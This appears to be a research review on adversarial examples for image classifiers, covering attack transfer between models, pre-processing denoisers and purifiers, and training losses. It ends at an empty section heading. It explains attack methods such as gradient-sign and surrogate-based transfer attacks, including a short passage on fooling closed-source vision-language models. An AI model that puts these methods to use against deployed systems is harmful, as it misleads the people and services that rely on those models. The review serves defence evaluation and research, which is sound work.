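# Transfer of adversarial examples between models, and pixel-wise losses in training pre-processing defences

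## Adversarial examples, pre-processing defences and two meanings of transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns images. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), includes a photograph that a standard classifier labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. When each pixel value is shifted by at most 4 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice, the same classifier mislabels the bird.

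*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another, even when the other network had a different number of layers or had been trained on different images. An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can therefore build a stand-in, create an image that fools it, and send that image to the real classifier. Defenders want a different kind of transfer, in which a network that cleans images before they reach a classifier keeps working when the classifier is replaced. Some researchers train such networks partly by comparing the cleaned image with the original, pixel by pixel, and one argument for doing so is that it helps the defence transfer to other classifiers.

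### Small changes, wrong labels

Write T(x) for the label that a classifier T gives to an image x. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for T if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and T(x′) ≠ T(x).

The inequality keeps the two images close, and the rest of the definition requires T to give them different labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives essentially the same definition but doesn't fix a number for "close". Many papers use the true label y instead of T(x), which is equivalent when T classifies x correctly.

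The number ε is the perturbation budget. It limits a different quantity depending on the distance measure: the number of changed pixels (L0), the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values (L2), or the largest change to any single value (L∞). Work on pre-processing defences mostly uses L∞. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8.

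To find such an image, attackers borrow the machinery of training. Training a network means computing how its loss (a number that measures how wrong its output is) would respond to a small change in each weight, and then nudging the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and nudges the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step:

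x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these small changes have an effect because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. Even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

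This one-step gradient-sign attack is fast, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that speed was its purpose, rather than finding the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent is the more patient version. It takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

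Here Π stands for the pulling back. With an L∞ budget, that just means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for any one image clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and projected gradient descent has been a standard test ever since. (A conjecture from clustering cannot rule out rare, much worse perturbations, as they acknowledged.)

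They also turned the attack into a method of defence. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

which in practice means attacking the network at every training step and teaching it the right label for the attacked image. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. That was a great improvement at the time, and it still left more than half of the images misclassified.

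### Cleaning the image instead of retraining the classifier

Adversarial training has to be repeated for every new classifier. *DBLP* (2025), a paper on image purification, lists this as one of the method's main drawbacks, and *NADD* (2026) adds that adversarially trained models do worse against kinds of attack they weren't trained on. A pre-processing defence instead puts a second network in front of the unchanged classifier. This report calls the second network the pre-processing model, P, and the classifier the target model, T, following *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021). An image x goes through P, and the cleaned image P(x) goes to T. The full model is T(P(x)), treated as one network. The weights of T stay frozen while P is trained. Other researchers call P a denoiser or, especially when it is a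 generative model, a purifier.

Pre-processing defences are attractive largely because they can require less training than adversarially training a classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained their denoiser on a set built from 30,000 photographs, for fewer than 30 passes. The adversarially trained model they compared it against had used 1.2 million photographs and about 200 passes. An organisation with a dozen classifiers could train P once instead of adversarially training each classifier, provided that a single P protects all twelve.

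A large purifier, however, slows down every prediction. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a purifier whose most accurate variant takes about 30 seconds to process a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images. Under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, a classifier using this variant still labels 75.83% of images correctly, against 63.35% for the best adversarially trained model in the paper's comparison. But AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of purifiers of this type, as Dou and colleagues point out. Under a 200-step attack that averages out the purifier's randomness, the figure drops to 62.13%, so the two defences are closer than the AutoAttack results suggest. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences, but not learned pre-processing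 on its own.

### Transfer for the attacker, transfer for the defender

Attack transfer means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Researchers measure it as the share of adversarial examples made on model A that model B misclassifies. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a logistic regression model on the answers, and made adversarial examples against that surrogate. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them. The same procedure against a Google classifier reached 88.94%. They knew nothing about the internals of either system. Attacks seem to transfer partly because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries.

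Defence transfer means that a pre-processing model trained with one target model also protects another, without retraining. Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser with the classifier Inception v3, then placed it in front of a ResNet. They tested it on adversarial images made on a third network, Inception v4, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The ResNet classified 48.6% of these images correctly on its own, 72.7% with the transferred denoiser, and 74.6% with a denoiser trained specially for it. The transferred denoiser therefore gave about nine tenths of the gain from the specially trained one, but lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly one percentage point.

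The claim about pixel-wise losses concerns defence transfer. Zhou and colleagues added such a loss to their training to improve what they call the "cross-model transferability" of P, a phrase that readers of the attack literature could easily misread. They reason that different classifiers share the same natural images, so pulling P's output towards the natural image should suit all of them. But Liao and colleagues' borrowed denoiser was trained without a pixel-wise loss, so some defence transfer happens without one.

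The two kinds of transfer are connected through P's training data. P learns from pairs of images, each made of an original and a copy attacked using a particular model. If perturbations made on different models have much in common, a P that has learned to remove one model's perturbations has a fair chance of removing another's. If they have little in common, P may learn to remove only the first model's. To reduce this risk, Liao and colleagues attacked three networks, singly and together. One of the three was a version of ResNet-50, a close relative of the ResNet that the borrowed denoiser later protected, so their result is probably weaker evidence about wholly unfamiliar classifiers than it seems.

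### Four ways to score a cleaned image

Each round of training uses an original image x with true label y, and an attacked copy x′. P processes x′ to produce a cleaned image P(x′), a loss function scores that image, and training adjusts only the weights of P to reduce the loss. Liao and colleagues compared four losses, which measure the remaining damage at different points. In the table, h(·) stands for the activations in a chosen layer of T, z(·) for its logits (the raw class scores that T converts into probabilities), and p(y; ·) for the probability that T gives to the true label.

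| Loss | Formula | What it compares | Needs T? | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | ‖P(x′) − x‖ | cleaned and original image, value by value | no | no |
| Feature | ‖h(P(x′)) − h(x)‖ | T's internal activations for the two images | yes | no |
| Logit | ‖z(P(x′)) − z(x)‖ | T's raw class scores for the two images | yes | no |
| Label | −log p(y; P(x′)) | T's prediction and the true label | yes | yes |

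The bars denote a distance. Liao and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences and take their features from the last convolutional layer of T. Zhou and colleagues use the L2 distance for their pixel-wise loss.

The feature, logit and label losses are all guided losses. To lower them, training has to pass gradients backwards through T to reach P, even though the weights of T never change. P therefore gets detailed information about which leftover errors matter to T, and that is also the worry, since what matters to T may not matter to another classifier. A pixel-wise loss has the opposite character. It counts an error in a patch of empty sky as heavily as an equal error on the bird's beak, and Liao and colleagues found that small leftovers can grow again as they pass through the layers of T. In exchange, the formula contains no classifier. (The training data still does, in a sense, because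 x′ came from attacking one.)

A defence can be trained both to reconstruct images and to help a classifier label them correctly. Zhou and colleagues minimise an adversarial loss, measured through T, plus a weighted pixel-wise loss. Dou and colleagues start from a purifier that learned to reconstruct images, then fine-tune it with a classification loss. Under the 200-step attack, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.57% to 62.13%, so guidance from a classifier can still substantially improve a strong modern purifier.

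### What the attacker knows

A defence can look excellent or useless depending on how much the attacker knows about T and, separately, on whether the attacker takes P into account.

A black-box attacker cannot look inside the system, but may be able to send queries and read the answers, or may have to rely entirely on a surrogate, as in the attack on Amazon's classifier. An oblivious attacker ignores P and computes the attack on the target model alone, looking for an x′ within the budget such that T(x′) ≠ y. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind, usually by sending gradients through the full model and looking for an x′ such that T(P(x′)) ≠ y. The categories overlap. An attack that makes images on Inception v4 and sends them to a defended ResNet is both black-box and oblivious. A black-box attacker may also know that a defence exists and train a surrogate of the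 whole pipeline, a case that Carlini and Wagner include under "limited knowledge".

A defence can perform much better against oblivious attacks than against adaptive ones. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that trained a digit classifier to label adversarial examples as a separate class. The defence caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made by an attacker unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, with perturbations that were on average only about 10% larger than those needed for an undefended network.

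Older papers need careful reading because the meaning of "white-box" has shifted. NIST now defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and its definition includes adaptive attacks on any defences present. Liao and colleagues (CVPR 2018) used the term for attacks computed on Inception v3 without the denoiser, though they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word. In those tests, at a budget of 4/255, the denoiser trained on logits kept accuracy at 75.2%. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) took the released code, ran projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together at the same budget, and reduced accuracy to 0%. They argue that resisting oblivious attacks is of no practical use, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

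That may be a little harsh on experiments meant to compare training losses, since a weak attack can still show a difference between them. But it does limit what can be concluded from the ResNet result, the clearest early case of defence transfer. Liao and colleagues never attacked the transferred denoiser and the ResNet as a single network, so their 72.7% measures how well the protection transfers against an attacker who does not know about the denoiser.

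## Why adversarial examples fool models they were not made for

In Liao and colleagues' experiment, an undefended ResNet mislabelled about half of the images that the researchers had built to fool Inception v4. The two networks have different layers and weights, and the researchers didn't use the ResNet to make the images. Random noise rarely has this effect, so the perturbations must have contained something that both networks respond to. Simple calculus explains part of this, but it is harder to explain why separately trained networks respond to the same tiny changes.

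### Two gradients and one small step

Call the attacker's own network model 1 and the network under attack model 2. At a given image x, each has an input gradient, g₁ or g₂, which records how its loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. If the attacker adds a small perturbation δ, model 2's loss becomes approximately

L₂(x + δ) ≈ L₂(x) + δ · g₂,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The attacker cannot see g₂, so they choose δ to hurt model 1. Under an L2 budget ε, the best small step runs straight along model 1's gradient: δ = ε g₁ / ‖g₁‖. Putting this step into the formula gives

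rise in L₂ ≈ ε (g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₁‖ = ε ‖g₂‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine measures their alignment. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative when the step would actually help model 2. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives this result and points out its ceiling, ε‖g₂‖, which is the rise an attacker would get by using model 2's own gradient.

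Suppose an "image" has only two pixel values, the budget is 0.1, and g₁ = (3, 4). The length of g₁ is 5, so the attacker's step is (0.06, 0.08). The table shows the results of applying this step to model 1 and to three possible versions of model 2.

| Model | Gradient | Cosine with g₁ | Rise in loss | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (3, 4) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, well aligned | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
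| Model 2, perpendicular | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, aligned and steeper | (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows that transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient as well as on alignment. The steeper model loses twice as much to the same step, so a smaller gradient in the target can reduce transfer. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrank a small digit classifier's input gradients and lowered its error under attack.

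With an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of g₁'s sign. To find how much model 2's loss rises, add the absolute values of its gradient's entries where the two gradients agree in sign, subtract those where they disagree, and multiply by ε. In the example, the step is (0.1, 0.1), and the perpendicular model's loss now rises by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A perpendicular gradient therefore doesn't guarantee safety from a sign attack, although over many thousands of pixels the positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

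All of this holds only for small steps or for losses that curve gently, and a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. For that, the perturbation must move the image across model 2's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

### How little alignment an attack needs

Measured gradients seem to count against this account. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared the input gradients of several large image classifiers and found that the cosine similarity between any two different models was close to 0. Yet untargeted adversarial examples, which only have to cause some wrong answer, transferred between the models.

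Part of the answer may be that "close to 0" is still enough. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.03 would look like zero in a table and still be ten times what chance produces. If the budget is 50 times what a direct attack on the target would need, a cosine of 0.02 is sufficient to first order. (That is rough arithmetic rather than a measurement, and the straight-line approximation is unlikely to hold over such a distance.)

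In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this slack by counting the perpendicular directions in which an attack can succeed. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as a misclassification requires. Then any step of the same length with a cosine of at least 1/5 to the gradient is enough, and they prove that up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can satisfy that condition at once. In general, the limit is 1/α², rounded down, where α is the fraction of the maximum rise that the attack needs, or the number of pixel values if that is smaller. The more such directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

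In experiments on handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations fooled a small fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the more usual kind for images, the averages fell to 15.18 and 2.24. The L2 limit of 5 was also large. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, it allows a change of about 46 out of 255 per pixel, far above the limits common in work on photographs.

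The same team measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was about 0.32 from it. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the source may therefore fail on the target, while one that continues a fifth further will often succeed. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which is still well within the perturbation budget.

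These measurements show that the vulnerable regions overlap, at least for small networks and simple images, but not why. Some of the shared weakness comes from the data, as Tramèr and colleagues also showed with an experiment that used no source model. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted each test digit along the difference between them, towards the other class. A person could still read the digits easily, but accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

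### What separately trained networks have in common

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task behave somewhat like a linear classifier trained on the same data. Linear classifiers trained on different samples end up with similar weights, because otherwise they wouldn't generalise. If deep networks behave roughly like these classifiers, their gradients and their mistakes should partly agree.

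They tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep network and passing them to two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear, and the other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to an input's distance from stored points and is far from linear. When the deep network and the softmax classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network.

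The gap of 30 points fits the linear explanation, but 54.3% is still high when there are nine possible wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, though they accept that linearity doesn't account for every error that transfers between models. Some digits may also look alike, so that any model that misreads a 4 tends to call it a 9.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the common cause in the data and dropped the requirement of linearity. In their framework a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

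E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature is "non-robust" if it helps to predict the label on ordinary images but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to see. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust ones. If they do, a perturbation that reverses those features for one network also reverses them for the other.

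The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a classifier on images that look mislabelled to a person, such as dogs labelled as cats. The researchers slightly perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. When the wrong classes were random, a new classifier trained only on these images still got 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy was still 43.7% when every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

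To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a mislabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if the models share fragile features, but five architectures is a small sample and the correlation could have other causes.

Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that two models can both be easy to fool without sharing weaknesses if they have learned different features. Adversarial examples normally transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier of 3s and 7s more than 60% of the time. The researchers then added to every image a pattern in two central pixels that revealed the class, but only through the product of the two values, which a linear model cannot use. The quadratic model came to rely on this pattern. Both models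 remained easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one did not fool the other.

The feature account also has gaps. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no useful feature; these don't transfer, and a classifier can't learn from them. Fragile features therefore explain transferable examples better than they explain adversarial examples in general. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between fragile and robust features. It argues that both rely on the same underlying patterns, and uses that link to make targeted examples that transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that similar geometry in two models' internal representations can also be enough for some attacks to transfer. Its evidence comes from language models, where attacks made directly on the internal representations transferred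 between versions fine-tuned from the same starting model.

The three classic accounts mostly explain different parts of transfer. Shared features explain why different models' gradients agree, linear behaviour lets a small agreement add up over many pixels, and the size of the vulnerable region determines how much agreement an example needs to transfer. None of them predicts how often examples made for one particular network will fool another, so researchers have to measure it.

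### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers usually measure transfer with a transfer matrix, which has a row for each source model and a column for each target. Each cell gives the result of testing the column's model on adversarial examples made using the row's model. When both are the same network, this is an ordinary white-box result. Some papers report success rates, and others report the target's remaining accuracy, which is 100% minus the success rate on the same images.

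A target model's ordinary mistakes can inflate an attack's measured success rate. If the target already mislabels 35% of clean images, an attack that does nothing will score around 35%. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that both models label correctly before the attack and that fool the source model afterwards. Many studies don't filter this way, so their success rates aren't comparable with filtered ones.

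Measured transfer also depends on the perturbation budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the common setting, an untargeted attack at 16/255, can overstate transfer because a perturbation that large may damage the image enough to confuse any model. They recommend untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test, alongside targeted attacks at 16/255, which can't succeed through general damage because they must produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks at 4/255 are too strict a test to be informative, since most have a success rate near zero. To compare targets of unequal strength, they divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. A transfer rate of 20% then counts as 0.5 against a target that a direct attack fools 40% of the time, but only 0.2 against one that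 it always fools.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. Most of the attacks used a ResNet-50 as the source, 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a budget of 16/255. The targets were eight standard classifiers, including the ResNet-50, and five defences. The defences included HGD, which is Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, and DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for six of the attacks.

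| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one gradient-sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 8.8 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM: ten smaller steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| TIM: smooths the gradient to imitate shifted images | 97.8 | 57.9 | 15.3 | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| P2FA: disturbs important internal features | 100.0 | 97.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 66.3 | 22.2 |
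| DRA: fine-tunes the source before attacking | 94.3 | 96.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 93.2 | 75.3 |
| OPS: combines image transformations with random perturbations | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 88.9 |

A ten-step attack fools the source model, a ResNet-50, twice as often as a one-step attack, but it does worse on all twelve other targets in the benchmark. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the source. The extra steps follow gradient directions that matter to the ResNet-50 and to few other models. The benchmark's averages partly hide the effect because they include the source. Excluding it lowers the average success rate from 30.3% to 28.7% for one step and from 27.7% to 21.7% for ten.

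The ranking of attacks depends on the target model. P2FA beats TIM by 40 points on VGG-16, a convolutional network like the source, but trails TIM by 10 points on DiffPure. OPS has the highest average of the single-source attacks, at 91.2%, but DRA does better against the adversarially trained model. Testing only on convolutional networks could therefore put a different attack first than testing on defences would. Some newer attacks also do worse than older ones they should have been compared with. For example, AdaMSI-FGM averages 39.9%, while the earlier VMI-FGSM averages 52.7%.

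The column for the adversarially trained model needs some suspicion. Weak attacks all score about 40% on it, whatever they do elsewhere, and that is probably close to the model's ordinary error rate. Targeted results point the same way, since all but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark succeed on at most 0.3% of images against this model. (The exception is OPS again, at 45.2%.)

Testing with only the ten-step attack overstates how much protection denoisers give. That attack gets past Liao and colleagues' denoiser 5.9% of the time, while OPS gets past it 98.1% of the time. An attacker using OPS does not need access to the denoiser or even need to know that it exists. Athalye and Carlini had already broken this defence by attacking the full model. By 2026 an oblivious attacker with a good transfer method could do nearly as well, at least at the large budget of 16/255.

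Many of the stronger methods average gradients over altered copies of the image, nearby points or several source models. The first-order argument suggests that this works because averaging preserves what the gradients have in common and cancels much of what is peculiar to one of them. Using four convolutional networks together instead of the ResNet-50 alone raises the success rate of a standard momentum-based attack from 14.5% to 32.2% on the vision transformer ViT, which has a very different architecture.

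### Commercial vision-language models

Attackers now apply the same reasoning to commercial models that answer questions about images. The owners of these models publish neither weights nor gradients, so attackers work on a group of open models. They usually change an image slightly until the open models represent it much like another image they have chosen, hoping that the commercial model will describe the chosen image instead.

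*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a component that transfers and a component specific to the surrogate. It cites earlier analysis that places most of the specific component in the high frequencies (fine detail that changes quickly from pixel to pixel), and it looks for a way to filter that out without relying on statistics from the surrogate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that matching parts of the two images more selectively works better on the unseen model than matching them uniformly, after a single gradient step. The proof extends the two-gradient argument above, but it assumes a certain separation between the models' gradients and a suitable step size,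 so it does not guarantee success against a commercial system.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between vision-language models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped the image encoder. Examples made on CLIP, a standard encoder, transferred only weakly to encoders trained for robustness.

### Adversarially trained models as sources

A robust model may be a good source of attacks on other models, even though it is hard to fool itself. An early result from Goodfellow and colleagues hinted at this. Examples made on their adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on their ordinary one, whereas examples made on the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one. But this comparison changes both the source and the target, and the ordinary network was much easier to fool.

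Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, separated the two. They used four small architectures as sources and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet validation images, two per class, with a budget of ε = 16/255. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages gradients over progressively brighter copies of the image. Each figure in the last two rows of the table is the targets' average accuracy over 32 source–target pairs, so a low number means strong transfer. The clean accuracies are averages of the paper's per-target figures.

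| | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard sources | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained sources | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained sources reduce accuracy more than standard sources do for both groups of targets. Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.16% accuracy when robust models attack other robust models. However, adversarially trained sources remove between 51 and 52 percentage points from either group, and the robust targets end up lower largely because their clean accuracy is lower. More surprisingly, robust targets lose only 16 points to standard sources but three times as much to adversarially trained ones. Anyone who tests a robust model only with examples from standard models will therefore badly overestimate its safety.

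Adversarially trained source models do not always produce examples that transfer better. Examples made on a standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, while those made on an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it only to 11.95%. Standard sources also transferred better within the EfficientNet and vision transformer families. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with a standard model from that family, but one who knows nothing about the target should probably use an adversarially trained source.

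Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely less on texture and more on objects, and that different robust models rely on the same objects. They illustrate this with maps of the pixels that matter most to each network. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relies on the head, body and legs, and the standard one on feathers and background. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' framework, since a model that can't use fragile features has fewer features available. But a few such maps are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

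The perturbation budget is a more serious concern, because the robust models were trained against perturbations of only 2/255 and the test used perturbations eight times as large. At that size, perturbations made on a robust model may visibly damage the object, which would hurt any classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn against confusing such damage with transfer. Their own tests at 4/255 support part of the result. Adversarial examples still transferred between robust classifiers, even across architectures. They also transferred between purifiers, at an average rate of 80.4% for different purifiers in front of the same classifier. But transfer between a robust and a standard model of the same architecture could be weak. The evidence is therefore stronger that examples made on robust models transfer to other robust models than that they transfer to models in general.

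Like an attacker, a defender who trains a pre-processing model must choose a source model for generating adversarial examples. The training images should carry perturbations that fool many classifiers, which is one reason some purifiers are trained on attacks that target internal features instead of a single classifier's labels.

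## What happens when a denoiser is trained on pixels alone

The obvious way to train a denoiser on pairs of attacked and original images is to make it turn each attacked image into its original. If it did this perfectly, every classifier that labels the original correctly would also label the cleaned image correctly. But real denoisers leave some error, and a pixel-wise loss measures the size of that error, not its effect on a classifier.

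Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried the idea on handwritten digits, and it worked well. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (from 784 pixel values to 128 numbers) and rebuilds it. They trained each autoencoder to map one classifier's adversarial examples back to the original digits. Without protection, the four classifiers misclassified practically all of their own adversarial examples. With an autoencoder in front, their error rates were between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder had been trained on a different classifier's examples. For instance, a convolutional network misclassified 7.7% of attacked digits behind an autoencoder trained on a small fully connected network's examples, and 2.6% behind one trained on its own. An autoencoder trained on digits with random noise added, and no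 adversarial examples, still reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

So a loss without a classifier produced substantial defence transfer as early as 2014. But digits are easy to restore because nearly every pixel is either ink or background. Liao and colleagues got a much worse result from a pixel-wise loss on photographs.

### One U-net, four losses

Liao and colleagues began with a convolutional autoencoder in front of Inception v3. Too little of the photographs' fine detail got through its narrow middle, and accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They therefore switched to a U-net, which has shortcuts around the middle. The first half of their U-net runs the image through five blocks of convolutions, four of which halve its width and height. The second half enlarges the result again in four blocks, each of which also receives the first half's features at the matching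 resolution. The output is an estimate d̂ of the perturbation, which the denoiser subtracts from the attacked image:

P(x′) = x′ − d̂.

This is an easier task than redrawing the whole photograph, and accuracy on clean images recovered to 75.3%.

For the training set, they attacked each of 30,000 ImageNet photographs in seven ways, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four were one-step attacks: one on each of three networks, including Inception v3, and one on all three together. The other three attacked all the networks together in two, four or eight steps. The perturbation limit varied at random from 1/255 to 16/255.

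They tested on 10,000 other photographs, with two groups of attacks. The first group targeted the three networks that had supplied the training images, with a one-step attack on Inception v3 and a four-step attack on all three. The second group used the same two kinds of attack on Inception v4, which had supplied no training images. They made all the attacks without taking the denoiser into account.

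Liao and colleagues trained the same U-net on the same images with a pixel, feature, logit or label loss. They call the version trained with the pixel loss the pixel guided denoiser. The other three losses were computed using Inception v3. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy, in per cent, on images passed through each denoiser. The last row gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained Inception v3 with no denoiser.

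| Loss | Clean images | Training networks, 4/255 | Training networks, 16/255 | Inception v4, 4/255 | Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Feature | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Logit | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Label | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| Adversarial training instead | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |

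The pixel-guided denoiser did not help against attacks on the training networks at a budget of 16/255. Inception v3 scored 13.8% with it and 14.4% without it, while the logit-guided denoiser raised the score to 69.2%. The pixel-guided denoiser did better against attacks from Inception v4 at the same budget, raising the score by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 31 for the logit-guided one.

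The 13.8% is an average of two quite different results, which Liao and colleagues list separately in their supplement. With the pixel guided denoiser, Inception v3 classified 21.8% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 5.9% under the four-step attack. Without it, the figures were 23.9% and 4.8%, so the denoiser made little difference to either.

The three guided losses performed similarly, and Liao and colleagues treat the differences among them as insignificant. The label-guided version did best on attacks from the training networks and slightly worse than the others on clean images and on the larger attacks from Inception v4. We would expect this pattern if a label loss ties the denoiser more closely to its own classifier. The label-guided version beat the logit-guided version by 4 points on the training networks' attacks at 16/255, but no other gap between the two was much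 more than a point.

### Less pixel error, worse classification

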